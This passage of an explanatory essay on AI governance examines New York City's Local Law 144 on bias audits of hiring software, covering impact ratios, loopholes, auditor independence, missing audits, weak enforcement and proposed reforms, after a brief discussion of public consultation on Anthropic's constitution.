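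Anthropic has also relied on invited advisers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists company staff and several Claude models as authors and acknowledges external reviewers. Anthropic has since held conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and civic leaders, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution. These people may know a lot about ethics, but they are not a sample of the public. Two interviewees in *Going public* had described the same preference for experts over laypeople.

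The later projects therefore weaken the paper's finding that labs have little incentive to publish, at least for the largest companies, but support its finding that participants lack decision-making power. Some critics doubt that company-run consultation can give participants that power. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that executives and officials are making major decisions about AI in private, without political accountability. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of labs and national governments. That would stop a lab from choosing the questions, though labs would still need a reason to follow the assembly's answers.

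## New York City's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 (LL 144), in effect since 5 July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. It applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers use this software to sift CVs, score personality tests and analyse video interviews.

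An employer that uses an AEDT to fill a job in the city must have an independent auditor test every year whether the tool's results differ by sex, by race or ethnicity, or by combinations of these, such as for Black women. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. It need not offer an alternative, such as review by a person, unless another law requires one, for instance to accommodate a disability. If it does offer one, the notice to applicants must explain how to request it.

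The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. It can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose a department store's software screens 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women advance:

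impact ratio for women = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

American employers usually judge such a figure by the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended it. The ratio alone neither proves nor rules out illegal discrimination. The rule is also unreliable when there are few applicants. If five of ten men and four of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.8, but if one fewer woman advances, it falls to 0.6.

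LL 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so the store has to publish its 0.60 but can go on using the software without changing anything. The DCWP also cannot keep a biased tool off the market, whereas the committee in the NHS proposal could at least have refused a developer access to data.

### What the law leaves out

The audit does not have to cover age, disability, religion or pregnancy. Most employers lease their tools from the vendors that build them, but those vendors have no duties under the law. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool counts as an AEDT.

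That decision depends on the phrase "substantially assist". Under the DCWP's rules, software meets the test if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two shops use the same software. The first gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, and the interview and references 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second weighs all three equally, so it doesn't need one. Someone who applies to both shops is protected by an audit only at the first, and has no formal way to challenge the second shop's decision.

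Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, traced the dispute over this phrase through 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups wanted the DCWP to delete the phrase because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Vendors and hiring platforms, which thought the law too broad and onerous, wanted to keep the phrase, and it stayed. One platform proposed replacing the independent auditor with an internal team. Few unions or other labour groups commented, and hardly anyone described what the details would mean for job applicants. Some of the researchers had already taken a position on the law in comments they submitted for civil society organisations.

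### What the auditors reported

Groves and colleagues then sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of them sold audits or related services, so the study mainly reflects the auditors' view of the law. Even they thought it was well-intentioned but not very effective, and one called it "the first pancake", meaning the one that always comes out badly.

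The interviewees disagreed on what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit by putting their data in order. Others did the audit and wrote the report, and several of them also advised clients on reducing bias. Two offered to certify that an audit had been done properly.

The law requires an independent auditor to have no financial stake in the tool or the employer. But it lets the employer choose and pay the auditor, and many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. Some saw no harm in also selling advice, while others thought an auditor should only give a verdict. Two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The researchers also heard of employers that had another department do the audit and called it independent.

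One auditor said that working with clients on how they managed their data improved the audits. But an auditor who helps fix a tool and then tests it is partly judging their own work, and one who hopes to sell more advice has a reason not to upset the client.

Getting the data was often harder than doing the calculation. Vendors often hold the records that employers need to meet their legal duty, and auditors described vendors that cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements. Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and a few argued that this made bias impossible. One assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. Auditors also reported that people in the field guessed ethnicity and gender from names, which the rules forbid.

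The rules gave little guidance on which applicants to include in an audit. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". In the department store example, leaving out 30 of the 70 rejected women would leave 70 women, of whom 30 advanced. Their selection rate would rise to 0.43 and their impact ratio to 0.86, which is above 0.8, although the software had not changed. The interviewees said they would never do this, but readers of the published summary could not tell whether an auditor had left applicants out.

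Auditors saw benefits in the law, which gave them a standard test. Some said it had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss how to use them. One told clients it was a "golden opportunity" to change their organisation. These accounts are plausible, but they come from people who sell audits, and the researchers did not check them with the clients' staff.

Groves and colleagues concluded that the law rested on a faulty theory of change, or account of how it was supposed to reduce discrimination. Employers would publish audits, applicants would use them to decide where to apply, and reputational pressure on employers would lead vendors to build fairer tools. This works only if employers publish bad results and applicants can find the audit, understand it and afford to turn down the job. An applicant who suspects discrimination still has to complain or sue, though a published audit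 could serve as evidence.

### The problem of the missing audits

New York City has roughly 200,000 employers, but the researchers found only 19 audits, five of them from vendors that had no duty to publish. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a policy report Groves wrote from the same research, cites the low number as proof that the penalties were too weak.

The evidence doesn't fully support that, because nobody knows how many of the 200,000 use software the law covers. Most may be small businesses that use none. Others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that their tool is exempt.

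A companion study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), tried to measure compliance more systematically. For the study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, restaurants or warehouses.

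Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use an AEDT, might not have heard of the law, might consider its tool exempt or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have put the report somewhere hard to find, or be withholding it. When the researchers emailed the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed that company's behaviour but may not have made its hiring fairer, since human recruiters can be biased too.

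There is better evidence that some employers hide bad results. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An interviewee quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute said, "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight," because the figure could help someone sue. The fear makes financial sense, because a federal discrimination case could cost far more than the fine for a single violation, which at the top rate would be $547,500 over a full year if the city ever imposed it.

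This also makes the published results hard to interpret. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from 13 reports, only nine were below 0.8. Hiring software may be fairer than its critics think, or employers with poor results may have kept them private. The researchers favoured the second explanation, partly because auditors had told Groves's team that many tools on the market fell below the threshold. They also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, but the employer did not reply when they asked why.

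### What the published audits contain

The largest collection of audits comes from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier study's, which counted individual ratios rather than whole audits. One audit can contain many ratios. An audit prepared for the broadcaster NBC has 23, and it would count towards the 53 per cent even if only one of them were below 0.8.

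The reported ratios may be wrong, because 83 per cent of the audits were missing data on some applicants' sex or race. Suppose the store's software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 120, and their ratio would fall to 0.75. If the software had instead selected all 20 women, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

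Gerchick and colleagues calculated the same kind of range for the real audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants were unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure dropped to 28 per cent. Both figures show that a reported ratio above 0.8 may not mean much, although neither measures how many tools were biased.

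Data quality was another problem. Employers can pool their records with those of other companies using the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, which the rules permit when there are too few real records. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the results were not evidence of how the tool treated real people.

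For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, whatever cut-off the employer uses. The required audit can therefore miss disparities in who gets an interview. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit gives a ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 per cent for men and 4 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

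### The city's enforcement

In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under LL 144. That December, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, summarises the findings.

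The DCWP had relied on complaints, but when state auditors made test calls about AEDTs to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department. The DCWP had checked 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the state auditors identified at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

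This is stronger evidence of a failure to enforce the law than the low number of audits, because the potential violations were in documents that the DCWP had already examined. The evidence doesn't cover employers that published no audit. According to DLA Piper, the DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That could help with null compliance, since an inspector who sees how an employer uses a score can judge whether the tool is exempt.

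The DCWP has since become a more active regulator in general. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under the DCWP's commissioner, Sam Levine, who had more money and staff. Stricter enforcement of LL 144 would produce more and better audits, but employers could still use a biased tool as long as they published the results.

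### Proposals for a stronger audit law

The Ada Lovelace Institute made six recommendations to governments planning audit laws of their own:

1. Define clearly which systems need an audit, with help from the people those systems affect. For hiring software, this would include workers and unions.
2. Set standards for auditors, keep their different roles separate, and create a body to certify auditors and check their work.
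3. Require companies to give auditors the data they need.
4. Choose measures that suit the country and the risk, and use other methods, such as citizen review boards, where no number will do.
5. Make audits lead to results for the public. Governments should keep a public register of audits in plain language, and people should be able to challenge the findings.
6. Give regulators the staff and powers to inspect companies, impose serious penalties and remove failing products. A system might have to pass an audit before anyone could sell it, as medical devices do in the United States.

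The public register would be the easiest to introduce. Applicants would no longer have to search for audits, a task at which many of the Cornell students failed, and employers could not quietly replace an old audit with a new one. The register would not reveal which employers had failed to submit an audit unless they also had to declare which tools they used.

Industry's complaint that the existing law is too onerous is partly justified, because a small employer has to answer for software it did not build and cannot inspect. Requiring the vendor to pass an audit before sale would move much of that burden to the company best able to fix the product. Employers would still need checking, because two of them can set different cut-offs on the same tool and get different results.

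An internal audit team is a less convincing proposal, because a legal right of access would let outside auditors see the same data as in-house staff without asking a company to judge itself.

An audit before sale would also need a pass mark, and 0.8 would be a risky choice. Wright and colleagues note that measurements tend to become less reliable once decisions depend on them. A vendor that couldn't sell a product scoring 0.79 would have a strong reason to find a more favourable sample, so rules on sampling and missing data would have to be set first.

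New York City may not have the power to require audits before sale. *Auditing Work* explains the exemption for vendors mainly by the city's limited jurisdiction, since most vendors are based elsewhere, while *Code & conduct* attributes it to lobbying. Both may be true, but if jurisdiction was the main obstacle, state or national governments would have to require these audits. The city could perhaps influence vendors indirectly by forbidding local employers to use tools that fail an audit.

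Illinois has gone further than New York City by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. The lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that the state's Human Rights Act has done this since 1 January 2026, and that it also requires notice when AI is used. An employer can therefore break Illinois's AI rules by using a biased tool. In New York City, an employer complies with LL 144 by publishing the audit, though other discrimination laws still apply.
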